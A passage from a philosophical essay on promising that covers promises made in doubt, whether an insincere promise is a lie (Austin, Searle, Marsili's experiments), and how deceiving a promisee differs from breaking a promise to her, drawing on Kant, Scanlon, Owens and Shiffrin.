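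Liberman's distinction is less helpful here. She counts doubt about a capability as external if the capability is outside the person's control. The translator's Japanese is outside his control this week, so his doubt is external, and external doubt is supposed to be harmless once the client knows about it. Yet he should not promise the translation, however keen and frank he is, because a promisor must believe he will be able to perform and he does not. But MacDonald may also lack this belief if the government is likely to take his land. One difference is that MacDonald can only wait for the government's decision, while the translator could attempt a page tonight. A promisor who can easily test his own ability seems to have a duty to do so before anyone relies on him.

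Promises that the promisor is unable to keep are also a problem for Beddor's weaker rule, which he himself thinks is too weak. If inability is an excuse, Paula's promise to buy her son a château would satisfy the rule. She knows that she will be unable to buy it, so she knows that she will buy it unless something excuses her. To avoid this result, the rule would have to exclude excuses that the promisor already expects to need, at least when the promisee does not expect them too.

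Even a promise to try can mislead, because it implies some chance of success. A translator who reads no Japanese can try by opening a dictionary, but if he promises to try, the client will assume he has some chance of succeeding. Kant's borrower would likewise mislead the lender by promising to try to repay, even though he could try.

### What to tell the promisee

According to Liberman, a promisor who doubts they can keep a promise does not deceive the promisee if both already know about the uncertainty or if the promisor explains it. Whether silence would make the promise a lie is a separate question. For the promisee to be able to plan, the explanation has to cover how likely failure is, what might cause it, and what will happen if the promisor fails.

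A listener learns very little about the chance of failure from "I'll try", since the luger and the car salesman can both say it. The translator could instead tell the client that he has translated two patents before and had to give up on one of them. This is more useful than an exact percentage that the translator has no way of working out.

The client also needs to know the source of the doubt, because it affects what she can do. If the documents may be late, she can send them sooner. If the translator puts work off, she can ask to see some pages every evening. If his Japanese is weak, she should probably hire somebody else. Naming the source largely answers Marušić's complaint about promises to try. If the translator has said that only his Japanese might stop him, he cannot later use that doubt to excuse failing to finish because he spent a week at the beach.

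The fallback is easy to leave out. Liberman points out that when the condition of a conditional promise is not met, the promisor owes nothing under it, not even an apology. So if the translator says "I'll do it if I can" and then finds he can't, that promise gives the client no claim on him. He would do better to promise that if he is stuck, he will tell her by Wednesday and then pay a colleague to finish the work. He can keep that promise even if he cannot translate the patent, provided he has found a willing colleague and set aside the money.

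Disclosing one's doubts does not make every promise acceptable. On Liberman's view, if MacDonald warned his daughter that he might give in to his friends, he would no longer be deceiving her, but he would still lack the commitment that good faith requires. Some promises are also hard to combine with a warning. A groom who vowed to be faithful and added that he put his chances at two in three would spoil the vow. He could instead raise his doubts with his fiancée well before the wedding, when she can still decide whether to marry him.

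In an emergency, even a conscientious promisor may have to promise without voicing doubts. D'Cruz and Kalef give the example of a child who will not jump from a burning building unless her parent promises to catch her. If a promise to try would not persuade her, they think the parent can be justified in promising outright, even against the evidence.

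## When a promise is a lie

The parent outside the burning building promises to catch her child although she doubts she can. She may be right to promise, but she may also be lying. Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false, but it is not obvious that someone who promises is stating anything.

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words*, pointed out that a person who says "I promise" is making a promise rather than describing one, just as a bride who says "I do" is getting married. If the groom already has a wife, or if the ship's purser conducts the wedding instead of the captain, nobody gets married, and Austin calls this a misfire. But someone who says "I promise" without intending to keep his word still makes a promise, although he abuses the procedure.

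Austin thought that a promisor must intend to perform and must believe that the promised act is feasible. A promise made without that intention or belief is an abuse and not a misfire, so Kant's borrower, who knows that he can never repay, has still made a promise. A seller who doesn't know that his painting burned last night does not abuse the procedure, because he thinks he can deliver it. Austin held that a mistake may excuse an act but does not generally make it void. He admitted that one might want to call it a misfire when people give away something that, unknown to them, is not theirs, but he set such cases aside. Grotius, who likened promises to transfers of property, had more reason to think that a promise to do the impossible misfires whatever the promisor believes.

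### Searle's conditions

The American philosopher John Searle, in *What Is a Speech Act?*, tried to state exactly what has to be true for someone to make a promise. He began with sincere promises. Apart from general requirements, such as that both people speak the language and that nobody is joking or under threat, his main conditions are:

- The speaker says that he himself will do something in the future.
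- The hearer would prefer him to do it, and he believes that she would.
- It is not obvious to both of them that he would do it anyway.
- He intends to do it.
- He intends his words to put him under an obligation to do it.
- He intends the hearer to recognise these two intentions from the ordinary meaning of his words.

A happily married man who promises his wife that he won't desert her next week will probably worry her, because people don't usually promise what is already obvious. Searle also thinks that a person can't promise that someone else will do something, only that he will make sure they do it. By this standard, Holmes's promise of rain is not a promise, though it can still be a guarantee.

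Searle's list of conditions for a sincere promise does not mention ability. He agreed that a sincere promisor believes he can do what he promises, but thought this needed no separate condition because nobody can intend to do something without thinking it possible. If he is right, Kant's borrower, who knows he cannot repay, does not intend to repay, however much he would like to, and is insincere in the same way as a borrower who has the money and has decided to keep it. This may be why Kant could switch so easily between "cannot" and "will not".

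Mendoza objects, in *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising*, that these conditions do not guarantee that the speaker can do what he promises, so a sincere promise may still be defective. The seller who has not heard about the fire makes such a promise. But the defect is in his circumstances, and he does not mislead the buyer about what he intends or believes.

### Whether an insincere promise binds

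If people could promise only what they intended to do, a liar could escape his obligation by proving that he had lied. Searle therefore revises his conditions for promising to cover insincere promises. The speaker need not intend to keep the promise, as long as he intends his words to make him *responsible* for intending to keep it. Searle's evidence is that saying "I promise to do it but I do not intend to" is absurd. The promise commits the speaker to intending to do it, so a liar has to hide that he doesn't.

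Austin reached the same conclusion from a line in Euripides, in which Hippolytus says that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. Austin preferred the plain saying that "our word is our bond". He argued that treating a promise as an inner, spiritual act, though it may look like the more serious view, would give Hippolytus a way out and give excuses to bigamists and to gamblers who don't pay their debts.

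On a minority view, an insincere promise is not a promise at all. Searle says speakers should use the words of a promise only if they intend to keep it, and he thinks hearers understand a promise by recognising the speaker's intentions. If a speaker does not intend to keep his word, there is no such intention for the hearer to recognise, and on this view the speaker has only imitated a promise.

People can break a rule of an activity and still take part in it. Searle compares making a false promise to throwing a match, which breaks the rule that each side tries to win. A team that throws a match has still played it and lost.

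The minority view also makes liars better off than people who were honest at first. If the borrower who promised £1,100 for a £1,000 loan meant to repay it but later changed his mind, he owes the lender the full £1,100. If he never meant to repay it, then on the minority view he promised nothing, so the lender could claim only the £1,030 that would repair the harm he did.

Searle's revision leaves a smaller gap, because it still requires the speaker to intend that his words will put him under an obligation. Searle says that a speaker who could show he lacked this intention would show that he had not promised. His example is Dickens's Mr Pickwick, whose landlady wrongly believes that he has proposed to her. Pickwick has a good defence, because he did not realise how she would take his words. A swindler might also say that he privately intended not to be bound when he said "I promise", but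 he knew how the lender would take the words and wanted her to take them that way. Lying about whether he would pay does not release him from the promise, so it would be odd if also lying about whether he meant to be bound did.

So Kant's borrower cannot free himself by saying that he never meant to repay. He might still say that he never *could* repay. Whether that frees him depends on the arguments about "ought implies can", and his insincerity makes no difference to them.

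### Saying that one will

Austin thought that an insincere promise is binding but is not a lie. He called it "perhaps misleading, probably deceitful and doubtless wrong". A man who says "I promise to pay" does promise, even if he doesn't intend to pay, so the words "I promise" are not false. At most, he falsely implies that he intends to pay.

Marsili (2016), in *Lying by Promising*, replies that the lie is in what the speaker promises, not in the claim to be promising. Someone who hates pizza and says "I assert that I love pizza" has lied about loving pizza, even though it is true that he is asserting it. In the same way, someone who says "I promise that I will feed the walrus" also asserts that he will feed it, because promising to do something involves asserting that one will. If he believes he won't, he asserts something he believes to be false.

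Marsili distinguishes a lying promise from a statement that is merely misleading. Someone who says "I ate three bananas" suggests that he ate no more than three. If he ate six, he has misled his listener, but what he said was true, and he could have added "in fact, I ate six" without taking anything back. Someone who promises to do something cannot add "in fact, I won't" and still have promised.

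Marsili's *Lying, speech acts, and commitment* (2020) adds an argument from responsibility. A witness who falsely says "I saw the defendant at the crime scene" is lying. It would be strange if she could avoid the charge by adding "I swear that" to the start of her claim, since swearing makes her more responsible for it. People who promise likewise take on more responsibility than people who merely announce what they will do, and people who only conjecture take on less. If a mechanic who expects to fail says "My guess is that it'll be ready by Friday", he deceives the customer, but on this account he does not lie to her.

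According to Marsili, a promisor also asserts that he will perform, so he is sincere only if he both intends to perform and believes that he will. Someone who promises a friend a lift at six sounds absurd if he adds that he doesn't intend to come, and just as absurd if he adds that he doesn't think he will. This suggests that promisors commit themselves to having both the intention and the belief.

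In Marsili's main example of a missing belief, a mechanic promises to repair a car by next week. He intends to do his best but thinks the damage is so serious that he will almost certainly fail. On Searle's conditions he is sincere, because he intends to repair the car and thinks it barely possible. On Marsili's account he is lying, because he doesn't believe he will repair it in time. Marsili notes Marušić's suggestion that such a promise may be irrational instead of insincere.

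One could resist Marsili's argument by denying that a promisor makes the relevant kind of assertion. Owens observes that people can tell others what they are going to do either by communicating an intention or by making a prediction. If "I will repair your car" only communicates the mechanic's intention, he has communicated it truthfully, and his low expectations do not make him a liar. But the customer wants to know whether she will have a car next week, and the mechanic knows that she will take his promise as a reason to think she will. Even if he has not lied, he has misled her about his chances.

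Belief comes in degrees, so Marsili counts an assertion as insincere only if the speaker thinks it more likely to be false than true. By that standard, a mechanic who thinks he has a 60% chance of keeping a promise would not be lying if he made it. He could still mislead a customer who expects better odds from a mechanic's promise.

### Not intending to and intending not to

Marsili describes insincere promises in two ways. When he sets out his theory, a promise is insincere if the speaker *intends not to* perform. When he describes his experiments and states his conclusions, it is enough that the speaker *does not intend to* perform. These descriptions differ when the speaker is undecided. Suppose a woman promises her brother that she will come to his birthday party but hasn't decided whether to go. She intends neither to go nor to stay away, so her promise is insincere only under the second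 description.

The wider version fits better with what promisors represent about themselves. Her brother will think she has decided to come, and she hasn't. Searle also holds that a sincere promise requires the speaker to intend to perform, so on his account she is insincere. Calling her a liar may seem harsh, though, particularly if she expects to decide to go.

Marsili's belief condition varies in the same way. It can require that the speaker believes they will not keep the promise, or only that they do not believe they will. Someone who promises with no idea whether they can keep their word meets only the second version.

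### What people call a lie

Marsili tested his account in three experiments, with help from Kurthy, who later re-examined the story of Walter's airport promise. They recruited native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

In one story, Coco is going to a party and promises his spouse, Baba, that he will not drink alcohol there. He intends to drink, but is almost certain that he won't be able to, because he believes the hosts do not serve alcohol. He therefore expects to do what he promised but does not intend to. In the other story, Coco is a mechanic who checks Baba's car and promises to repair it by next week. He intends to try, but is almost certain that he will fail because the damage is too serious. Each story also has a simpler version in which Coco neither intends nor expects to keep the promise.

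In the first experiment, 166 people each read one of the four versions and answered yes or no to whether Coco told a lie. Of the 81 people who read the simpler versions, 77 said yes. The second experiment, with 104 people, used a seven-point scale instead, in case people had wanted to give an answer in between. The third, with 55 people, used only the two harder versions. Participants answered both whether Coco had said something deceptive and whether he had told a lie, so that they could criticise him without calling him a liar.

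| Experiment | How people answered | Said Coco lied at the party (intention missing) | Said Coco lied about the car (belief missing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes or no | 40 of 44 | 30 of 41 |
| 2 | Seven-point scale | 21 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| 3 | Yes or no, with a separate question about deception | 24 of 26 | 26 of 29 |

In the first experiment, people were less willing to say the mechanic lied. Marsili suggests they may have judged him less harshly because he meant to do what he could and was at fault only for promising too much. But the two stories differ in many other ways, and the gap had disappeared by the third experiment. About one in seven people who read either of the harder versions said the question was not easy to answer, compared with one of the 81 who read the simpler ones.

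The stories differ because it is difficult to construct one that works both for intending without expecting and for expecting without intending. A mechanic can intend to repair a car while expecting to fail, but it is much harder to imagine one who expects to repair a car deliberately without intending to. This is easier to imagine with refraining, since a man can expect not to drink, without intending not to, simply because nobody will offer him a drink.

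The party story shows that a person can misrepresent a commitment without breaking it. Coco will probably go home sober, having done what he promised, yet most people thought he had lied. Baba will probably also be right to believe that he won't drink, but he has deceived her about his intention.

However, this result does not follow from Marsili's claim that promisors assert that they will perform. Coco asserts that he will not drink, and he believes it. To count his promise as a lie, Marsili must say that someone can lie by misrepresenting an intention, without asserting anything he believes to be false. Austin could reply that Coco was deceitful and that people used the word "lie" loosely.

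There is some evidence that people use the word "lie" loosely. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2022), in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, showed 400 people fourteen stories in which a speaker suggests something he believes to be false without saying it. In ten of the stories, people generally judged that he had lied. Their answers closely followed how far they thought he had committed himself to what he suggested. So calling a promise a lie does not show that the promisor asserted anything false. Since promising is one of the strongest ways to commit oneself, the findings would also explain why people are so ready to call insincere promises lies, whether or not every promise contains an assertion.

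In the repair story, Coco also tells Baba not to worry after examining the car, so some participants may have thought he was lying about the damage he had just seen. A version in which he explains how bad the damage is and then makes the same promise would show how much the promise itself leads participants to judge that he lied.

### Doubting that one can and knowing that one cannot

Marsili deliberately describes the mechanic as almost certain, rather than certain, that he will fail, because Marsili thinks people cannot rationally intend to do what they are certain they won't do. If the mechanic were certain, we could not use the story to separate his intention from his belief.

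The experiments therefore do not directly test someone like Kant's borrower, who knows that he cannot repay. On Marsili's account, his promise is more clearly a lie than the mechanic's, since he neither believes that he will repay nor, if he is rational, intends to. The simpler versions of the stories come closest to his case, but in those Coco has no wish to keep his promise. The borrower might strongly wish that he could repay, and people might be more reluctant to call him a liar for that reason. That reluctance seems unjustified, because the lender asked only whether he would repay.

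### Three mechanics

Suppose a car's engine has a crack that nobody could repair within a week, and three mechanics each promise the owner that the car will be ready by Friday. All three promises are impossible to keep from the start.

Dev has found the crack and knows he cannot repair the car in time. If he promises to, he lies even if he says nothing about his ability, because the owner cannot believe that he *will* repair the car without also believing that he *can*.

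Marie promises to repair the car without opening the bonnet. She wants the work and would be glad to do the repair, but she has no idea whether she can, and she knows that the noise the engine is making often means serious damage. She does not lie on the narrower version of Marsili's belief condition, because she does not believe that she will fail, but she does on the wider version, because she does not believe that she will succeed either. She is reckless either way, because the owner will assume that a mechanic who promises has some reason to think she can do the job, and Marie knows that she has none. If she left the bonnet closed because she suspected she would find serious damage, she is even closer to lying.

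A mechanic can also be careless without being reckless. If Marie had glanced at the engine and concluded that it needed only a new belt, she would have believed she could keep her promise, but she would still be at fault if any competent mechanic would have looked further.

Tom inspects the engine properly and runs the usual tests, but they do not reveal the crack because of where it is. He intends to repair the car and has good reason to believe he will. He tells the owner something false, but he accurately represents his intentions and what he knows about his chances, so he has made an honest error.

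If inability cancels the obligation to repair the car, it does so for both Tom and Dev, because neither can repair it. They differ in that Dev lied when he promised and Tom did not. But if Tom discovers the crack on Wednesday and then assures the owner that the car will still be ready on Friday, he is lying too.

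## How misrepresenting a commitment wrongs someone, and how breaking it does

Suppose a lender gives four men £1,000 each, and each promises to pay her £1,100 in a year's time.

- Kant's borrower knows that he will never have the money.
- Henry reasonably expects to pay her out of his wages. But his employer has already collapsed without telling the staff, and he will have nothing when the year is up.
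- Liam could pay but plans to disappear with the money. Months later he thinks better of it, and he pays in full on the day.
- Rufus intends to pay and has the means. On the day, he decides that he would rather keep the money, and he tells her so.

Only Liam pays, and he is one of the two who lied to her.

| Borrower | Misrepresentation? | Breach? | When he wronged the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's borrower | Yes | No, if inability cancels the obligation to repay | When he promised |
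| Henry | No | No, if inability cancels the obligation to repay | Never, unless he hides the bad news later |
| Liam | Yes | No | When he promised |
| Rufus | No | Yes | When he refused |

Henry gives the lender a false idea of what he can do, but neither knowingly nor carelessly, so he does not misrepresent his commitment. He also doesn't seem to wrong her by not paying, since there is nothing he should have done differently. This holds even if he still owes her £1,100 on the day, as someone who rejects "ought implies can" might say. Once he hears about the collapse, though, he starts to deceive her if he lets her go on counting on the money.

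Rufus decides only on the day, so he never deceives her. If he had decided in the ninth month and kept quiet, she could also complain that for three months he let her believe something he knew was false.

Kant's borrower and Rufus leave the lender equally short of money, but she can complain that Kant's borrower should never have made his promise, and that Rufus should have kept his. She could make both complaints against a man who lied to her and then refused to pay although he could have paid.

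### Kant's two explanations of the lying promise

Kant's better-known explanation is that the borrower acts on a rule that would defeat itself if everyone followed it. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes this to mean that the action would no longer get the person what he wants. If everyone who needed money made false promises to get it, such promises would stop working, so the borrower depends on other people not doing what he does.

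Liam acts on the same rule when he promises, and paying later does not change that. Henry's rule is to borrow when he has good reason to expect to repay. Everyone could follow it, because lenders can tolerate some bad luck.

Rufus's case is less clear. When he borrowed, his rule was as good as Henry's. A year later, he acts on the rule of keeping borrowed money whenever he would rather not return it. If everyone did that, nobody would lend, and he would never have had a loan to keep. But he already has the money, and he can keep it whether or not anyone believes him, even if every other borrower starts refusing to repay too. So whether his rule defeats itself depends on whether his purpose is to live off loans or only to hold on to this one.

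Allen Wood, in a translator's note to Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, doubts that the test could establish a duty to keep promises, because he thinks it can rule out particular rules of action but cannot produce positive duties. He adds that in the later *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant treated promising as a matter of enforceable right, and denied that anyone could or needed to prove that people ought to keep their promises.

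Kant's other explanation is that the borrower uses the lender merely as a means. She cannot agree to the way he treats her or share his end. Korsgaard stresses the word "cannot". The lender might be happy for him to keep the money forever, but he has given her no chance to decide that. She thinks she is helping him to have £1,000 for a year, when she is helping him to have it permanently. Onora O'Neill similarly takes the test to be whether people could consent, not whether they would have.

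Korsgaard thinks a lender who sees through a false promise and hands over the money anyway still does not agree to the false promise. If the lender tells the borrower to "never mind that nonsense, just take this money", she is giving him a handout. If she says nothing, she is only pretending to accept his promise. A false promise can work only on someone who does not know it is false.

This explanation identifies the person wronged better than the universal rule does. A man who makes an exception of himself seems unfair to everyone who follows the rule, whereas a man who deceives the lender takes a decision away from *her*. It also explains why Liam wrongs her. For months she contributed to a purpose he had hidden from her, and paying her in December cannot give her the choice she should have had in January.

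Rufus's refusal to repay the loan resembles theft more than a lie. The lender knew his purpose when he borrowed and could share it, and she knows exactly what he is doing when he refuses. But Korsgaard says that agreement requires some power over what happens as well as knowledge of it. The lender cannot agree to Rufus keeping the money against her will, because if she agreed, she would be giving it to him.

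Even so, the explanation assumes that she has a right to repayment. If Rufus had received the £1,000 as a gift and refused to hand over £1,100, he would also be acting against her wishes, but he would not be wronging her. So Kant's second explanation applies to Rufus only if a separate account explains why his promise gave her a right to the money.

### Scanlon's four principles

Scanlon thinks that the duty to keep promises belongs to a larger family of duties about the expectations people create in others. He sets out four principles. Lee, in *Scanlon's Principle M*, gives the full wording of the one about manipulation, and Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, quotes the ones about due care and fidelity. In simpler terms, and leaving aside special justifications, they are:

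- **Manipulation (M).** A person must not get someone to do something by leading her to expect a return that he does not intend to make, if he can foresee that she will lose significantly when he doesn't make it.
- **Due care (D).** A person must take care not to give others reasonable but false expectations about what he will do, if he has good reason to think that they would lose significantly by relying on them.
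- **Loss prevention (L).** A person who has led someone to expect something, and is not going to do it, must protect her from the resulting loss.
- **Fidelity (F).** A person who has deliberately given someone an assurance she wanted must do as he said unless she agrees otherwise.

Kant's borrower violates M. He can certainly foresee the lender's loss, and if Searle is right that nobody can intend what he thinks is impossible, the borrower does not intend to pay. He would violate M even if he had avoided the word "promise". According to the course notes in Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), Scanlon begins with people who mislead others into helping them without any promise, or without any shared custom of promising, and he thinks they still act wrongly.

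Liam also violates M, even though he repays the lender in full. M concerns the loss she *would* suffer if he did not pay, so he has already violated it when she hands over the loan. He then owes her repayment under F, and he meets that obligation.

Henry violates neither M nor D. If he had left a worrying letter from his employer unopened, he would have violated D, which covers borrowers who are careless but not dishonest. Even if he has been careful, L requires him to warn the lender as soon as he learns that he cannot pay, before she spends money she will not receive. He has given her the assurance that F describes, but he can cite his inability to pay as a special justification for not paying.

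Rufus complies with M and D and then violates L and F. According to Pomona College, L allows compensation instead of performance, but F does not. If Rufus returned her £1,000 and added the £30 she could have earned elsewhere, he would have protected her from loss as L requires, but he would still owe her another £70 under F.

Scanlon defends this stricter duty with a case called the Guilty Secret. A man asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have behaved the same way without the promise, so he loses nothing by relying on it. Scanlon concludes that people value assurance about what others will do, apart from any use they make of it. If that is right, Rufus could wrong the lender even if she had made no plans for the money.

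### A lender who expects nothing

In Scanlon's Profligate Pal case, a man promises to repay a loan. The lender expects nothing back and accepts his promise only to avoid humiliating him, so if he doesn't pay, she has not been wrong about anything. He still seems to owe her the money, so a promise can create an obligation without deceiving anyone or even changing what anyone expects.

Principle F does not explain this obligation, because Pal has no good reason to think he has assured her of anything. Scanlon's appeal to gratitude seems too vague to explain it either. Gratitude might lead Pal to return the favour one day, but it does not explain, as his promise does, why he owes exactly £1,100 on a particular date.

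Korsgaard's lender who sees through a lie seems to conflict with this, since on Korsgaard's account she either makes a gift or only pretends to accept the promise. The two cases are compatible if one separates what the lender believes from what she accepts. If she declines the promise, the borrower owes her nothing under it, because, as Owens says, promises are valid only if the promisee accepts them. But she can disbelieve a man's promise and still hold him to it. Suppose she thinks, "He has no intention of paying, but I'll have his word for it and ask for the money in December." She has not agreed to be deceived, and he has not deceived her. But she has accepted the right to be paid, so her disbelief would be a poor defence for him if he refused to pay in December.

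He still treated her badly in January by trying to deceive her. A failed deception may be a lesser wrong than a successful one, but it is still a wrong, and Pal does not commit it if he means what he says each time.

### Is breaking a promise a way of being untruthful?

Owens mentions two philosophers, Richard Price in the eighteenth century and Geoffrey Warnock in the twentieth, who tried to explain both wrongs as one by deriving the duty to keep promises from the duty to be truthful. Rufus said "I'll pay you in a year", and on this view his refusal is wrong because it makes what he said untrue.

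Being truthful does not usually require people to make their statements true. Owens imagines a man whose friend will enjoy a party only if he stays away. He tells her that he would love to go, but that his doctor expects a vaccine to keep him in bed for two days. This may reassure her more than a promise would, since it does not depend on his resolve. But if the doctor is wrong and he feels fine, he is free to go, though perhaps he should warn her. If he had promised to stay away, a warning would not be enough.

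Owens says that people who predict their own behaviour must not mislead, must have reasonable grounds, and must give a warning if the prediction is going to fail. Rufus did all of this except give an early warning, and he could not have warned her before he changed his mind. If breaking a promise were only a failure of truthfulness, he would have done nothing wrong.

Liam's case makes the problem worse. He said something he did not believe but made it come true, whereas Rufus believed what he said but did not make it come true. A single duty of truthfulness that both men violated would therefore have to combine two separate duties, one to say only what one believes and another to make one's words come true.

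According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elinor Mason has argued for a related view, that promises are one way of inducing trust and that the harm of breaking them is the harm of misleading people. This fits the case in which Rufus decides early to break his promise and keeps quiet. It fits less well when he changes his mind on the day and says so, because he never lets the lender believe anything he thinks is false. Even if his promise misled her in hindsight, that would not explain why he wronged her, because Henry's promise also misled her in hindsight and Henry did not wrong her.

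The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's account of giving one's word offers a better comparison. On her view, a promise invites the promisee to rely on it, both by believing it and by planning around it. People can also give their word about facts. Owens describes someone who sells a house and assures the buyer that it has no subsidence. Under English law, if the house is then at risk of collapse, the seller must pay to prevent this or compensate the buyer. Here the seller does owe the buyer the truth of what he said, much as Rufus owes the lender the truth of "I'll pay you".

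But this makes some statements of fact look like promises, rather than making promises look like ordinary statements. Owens points out that the seller takes on this responsibility only if he means to, and can avoid it by telling the buyer to make her own inquiries. Nobody can escape the ordinary duty to be truthful with a disclaimer like that, because a man who says "The house is sound, but I'm not undertaking to be honest" has withdrawn his claim about the house.

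Thomson's account also depends on reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that no one has wronged the promisee unless she has suffered some loss or harm. This fits the case of Rufus, who has the lender's £1,000. It fits the Guilty Secret less easily, especially if the story spreads only among strangers and the man never hears of it.

### Is a lying promise wrong only because it may lead to a breach?

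The opposite reduction starts from the duty to keep promises. On this view, a man who lies about intending to keep a promise does wrong only because he makes it likely that he will break it.

Liam is the obvious counterexample, since he lied and then kept his promise. A defender can answer that Liam still took an unjustified risk with the lender's money. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has also done wrong.

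This answer does not help with Kant's borrower. If "ought implies can" is true, he has no obligation to repay, because he cannot repay, so his promise carries no risk of breach. It would follow that his lie was harmless because he had no chance of repaying, which is absurd. The defender might instead appeal to the risk that the lender will not get her money, whether or not anyone breaches an obligation. But an honest borrower can also expose her to that risk. Suppose he tells her that his business will probably fail and leave him with nothing, and she lends to him anyway at a high interest rate. He may be a worse risk than Liam, but he has not wronged her, because she knew what she was agreeing to.

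A case can also involve the lie without the risk. Suppose Liam's aunt knows what he is like and has secretly arranged to pay the lender if he doesn't, so the lender's money is safe from the start. Liam has still lied to the lender about what he means to do, and she would have reason to resent it if she found out.

W. D. Ross, in his lecture in the Gifford Archives, suggests a subtler way of treating a lie as a breach. He discusses a rich miser who pretends to be poor to get someone to promise him £100. Ross tentatively thinks the promise does not bind, because the two men were talking under an implied contract to tell each other the truth and the miser broke it. The clear advantage of applying this idea to Kant's borrower is that "ought implies can" does not excuse his breach of that implied contract, since he could have told the truth even though he could not repay the loan.

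But people probably don't need a contract to owe each other honesty. A stranger who gives someone wrong directions for fun wrongs her with his first words, before the two could have agreed on anything. Even if there were an implied contract to tell the truth, he entered it insincerely if he never meant to keep it, and explaining why that was wrong would require a second implied contract.

### What the lender can forgive and what she can cancel

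A promisee can release a promisor from a promise, but a person who has been deceived has no similar power to cancel the deception. If the lender tells Rufus on the eve of payment to keep the money, he no longer owes it and cannot break his promise by keeping it. If she says the same to Liam, he no longer owes the money either, but he has still lied to her, even if she forgives him.

Part of the difference is only timing. Once Rufus has refused to pay, the lender cannot undo that either, though she can forgive him and decide not to ask for compensation. But for a year before that, she could decide whether his not paying would wrong her. She never has such a period with a lie, because she would need to know about it beforehand, and then it would not deceive her. If she asked Liam to say he would pay, whether or not he meant it, the words might comfort her or satisfy her accountant, but he would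 not be lying to *her*.

Deception can also cast doubt on a release from a debt. Suppose Kant's borrower tells the lender in December that he has been unlucky, and she cancels the debt out of pity, thinking he is an honest man like Henry. On Korsgaard's view of agreement, she does not know enough about what is going on to agree to it, so it is doubtful that she has released him from anything he might owe. If she learned the truth, she could reasonably say that she had meant to forgive an honest borrower's debt.

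### What Rufus takes from the lender

If breaking a promise is a separate wrong from deceiving someone, we should be able to say what the promisee loses besides money and a true belief. Owens thinks she loses the authority that the promise gave her. He contrasts people's interest in having this authority with their interest in correct information, which explains the duties not to lie and to have grounds for what one says. Liam acts against the lender's interest in information, and Rufus acts against her interest in authority.

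Owens argues for this by imagining a world in which everyone is decent and gives proper weight to other people's interests. People there could coordinate by telling each other what they intended, so nobody would need promises if promises existed only to make people predictable. But someone who wanted a lift home might still want it to be up to *her* whether she got one. The driver may discover that she is unfit and that the long walk would do her good. He might reasonably change his mind if he had only announced an intention, but if he promised, she can insist on the lift.

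He adds that a promise can even make people less likely to do what they promised. Someone who hates being bound might gladly drive a friend home if left free, but look for an excuse after promising to do it. The friend may know this and still want the promise. She cannot want it for the information it gives her, because she would be surer of getting home without it.

This explains why Rufus does not put things right by offering the lender her £1,030. He has decided for himself what she was entitled to decide. It also explains why a promisor can wrong someone even when he has good reasons for what he does. In an example from Owens's later paper, a man who has promised to go on holiday with a friend suffers an injury that would not by itself justify staying at home, and also receives a tempting invitation to go elsewhere. Owens thinks that the man may be justified overall in accepting the invitation,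 but that he still wrongs his friend, because he is acting partly on attractions that his promise required him to ignore. Similarly, Rufus might be able to do more good with £1,100 than the lender would, but he gave up the right to act on that kind of consideration.

Henry's case is different because, according to Owens, a promisor can respect the promisee's authority and still fail her if the promised act turns out to be impossible. If Henry tells the lender as soon as he knows and asks what she wants him to do, he treats the matter as hers to decide, even though little is left to decide.

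Banks want to be paid, and one may doubt that they also care about having authority over their customers. Owens replies to this sort of objection that people accept promises for many reasons, and that he is explaining why the practice of promising exists, not why anyone accepts a particular promise. This is fair, but it leaves him with less to say about what Rufus takes from a bank that wanted only the money.

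Shiffrin objects to explaining the duty to keep a promise as a duty not to exploit a useful custom or not to harm people who have relied on the promise. She thinks these explanations overlook how much people need promises to conduct their closest relationships with equal respect.

A loan between friends shows what Shiffrin may have in mind. Once Rufus has borrowed the money, he is in the stronger position because he has it. His promise restores some balance. His friend need not watch how he spends the money or stay in his favor until December, because she can expect repayment as something he owes her. When he refuses, she has to plead for her own money or give it up, and either way he has made her depend on his goodwill. He could do this to her even if she had half expected it. Shiffrin's account fits strangers and banks less easily, since they have no friendship to keep equal, though even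 a stranger can resent having to beg for what someone promised her.

### People outside the promise

On views that ground promises in a social practice, Rufus may also wrong everyone who keeps their word. Liberman, in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, accepts that he might but calls this a secondary wrong, because he owed payment to the lender and not to society. Ross doubts that a single breach usually does the practice much harm. He thinks a flagrant one can even strengthen it, and that Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality in 1914 left impartial observers more convinced that states ought to keep treaties. If Rufus could wrong society only by weakening trust, a breach flagrant enough to strengthen the practice might not wrong society at all. The complaint that he is free-riding avoids this problem because it does not depend on damage to the practice.

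Some outsiders have more to lose. Suppose the lender plans to spend her £1,100 on a new roof. Her roofer is in the room when she makes the loan. Nobody promises him anything, but he hears the promise made to her and buys £600 worth of tiles that he cannot return.

If the borrower is Kant's or Liam, he has misled the roofer as well as the lender. Owens observes that people can take on responsibility for what they say without meaning to. His example is a man who makes wild claims to an audience that plainly does not believe him, but who should have realised that more trusting people would overhear. He wrongs those people if they rely on his claims, even though he was not speaking to them. Kant's borrower likewise cannot excuse himself by saying he was talking only to the lender if he could see the roofer taking out his order book.

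Rufus did not break a promise to the roofer, because he never made him one. The lender could have released Rufus without asking the roofer, and the roofer could not then have complained that Rufus failed to pay the lender. But if Rufus knew about the tiles, he may owe the roofer something under principles D and L, which protect people who rely on expectations that others have given them. These principles would require Rufus to be honest and careful about what he led the roofer to expect, and to warn him if the payment was not going to come. If Rufus had changed his mind a week before the roofer bought the tiles, a telephone call would have satisfied what he owed the roofer, but not what he owed the lender.

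The same is true of Henry. When he finds out about his employer, he should ring the lender first, but if he knows the roofer is about to order tiles, he should ring the roofer too.

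## Fraudulent promises in law

A lender can sue any of the four borrowers for breach of contract if he doesn't pay, and for deceit, or fraud, if he lied to get the money. However, deceit requires a false statement of fact, and a borrower who says what he means to do next year may not seem to have stated any fact.

### Misstating an intention

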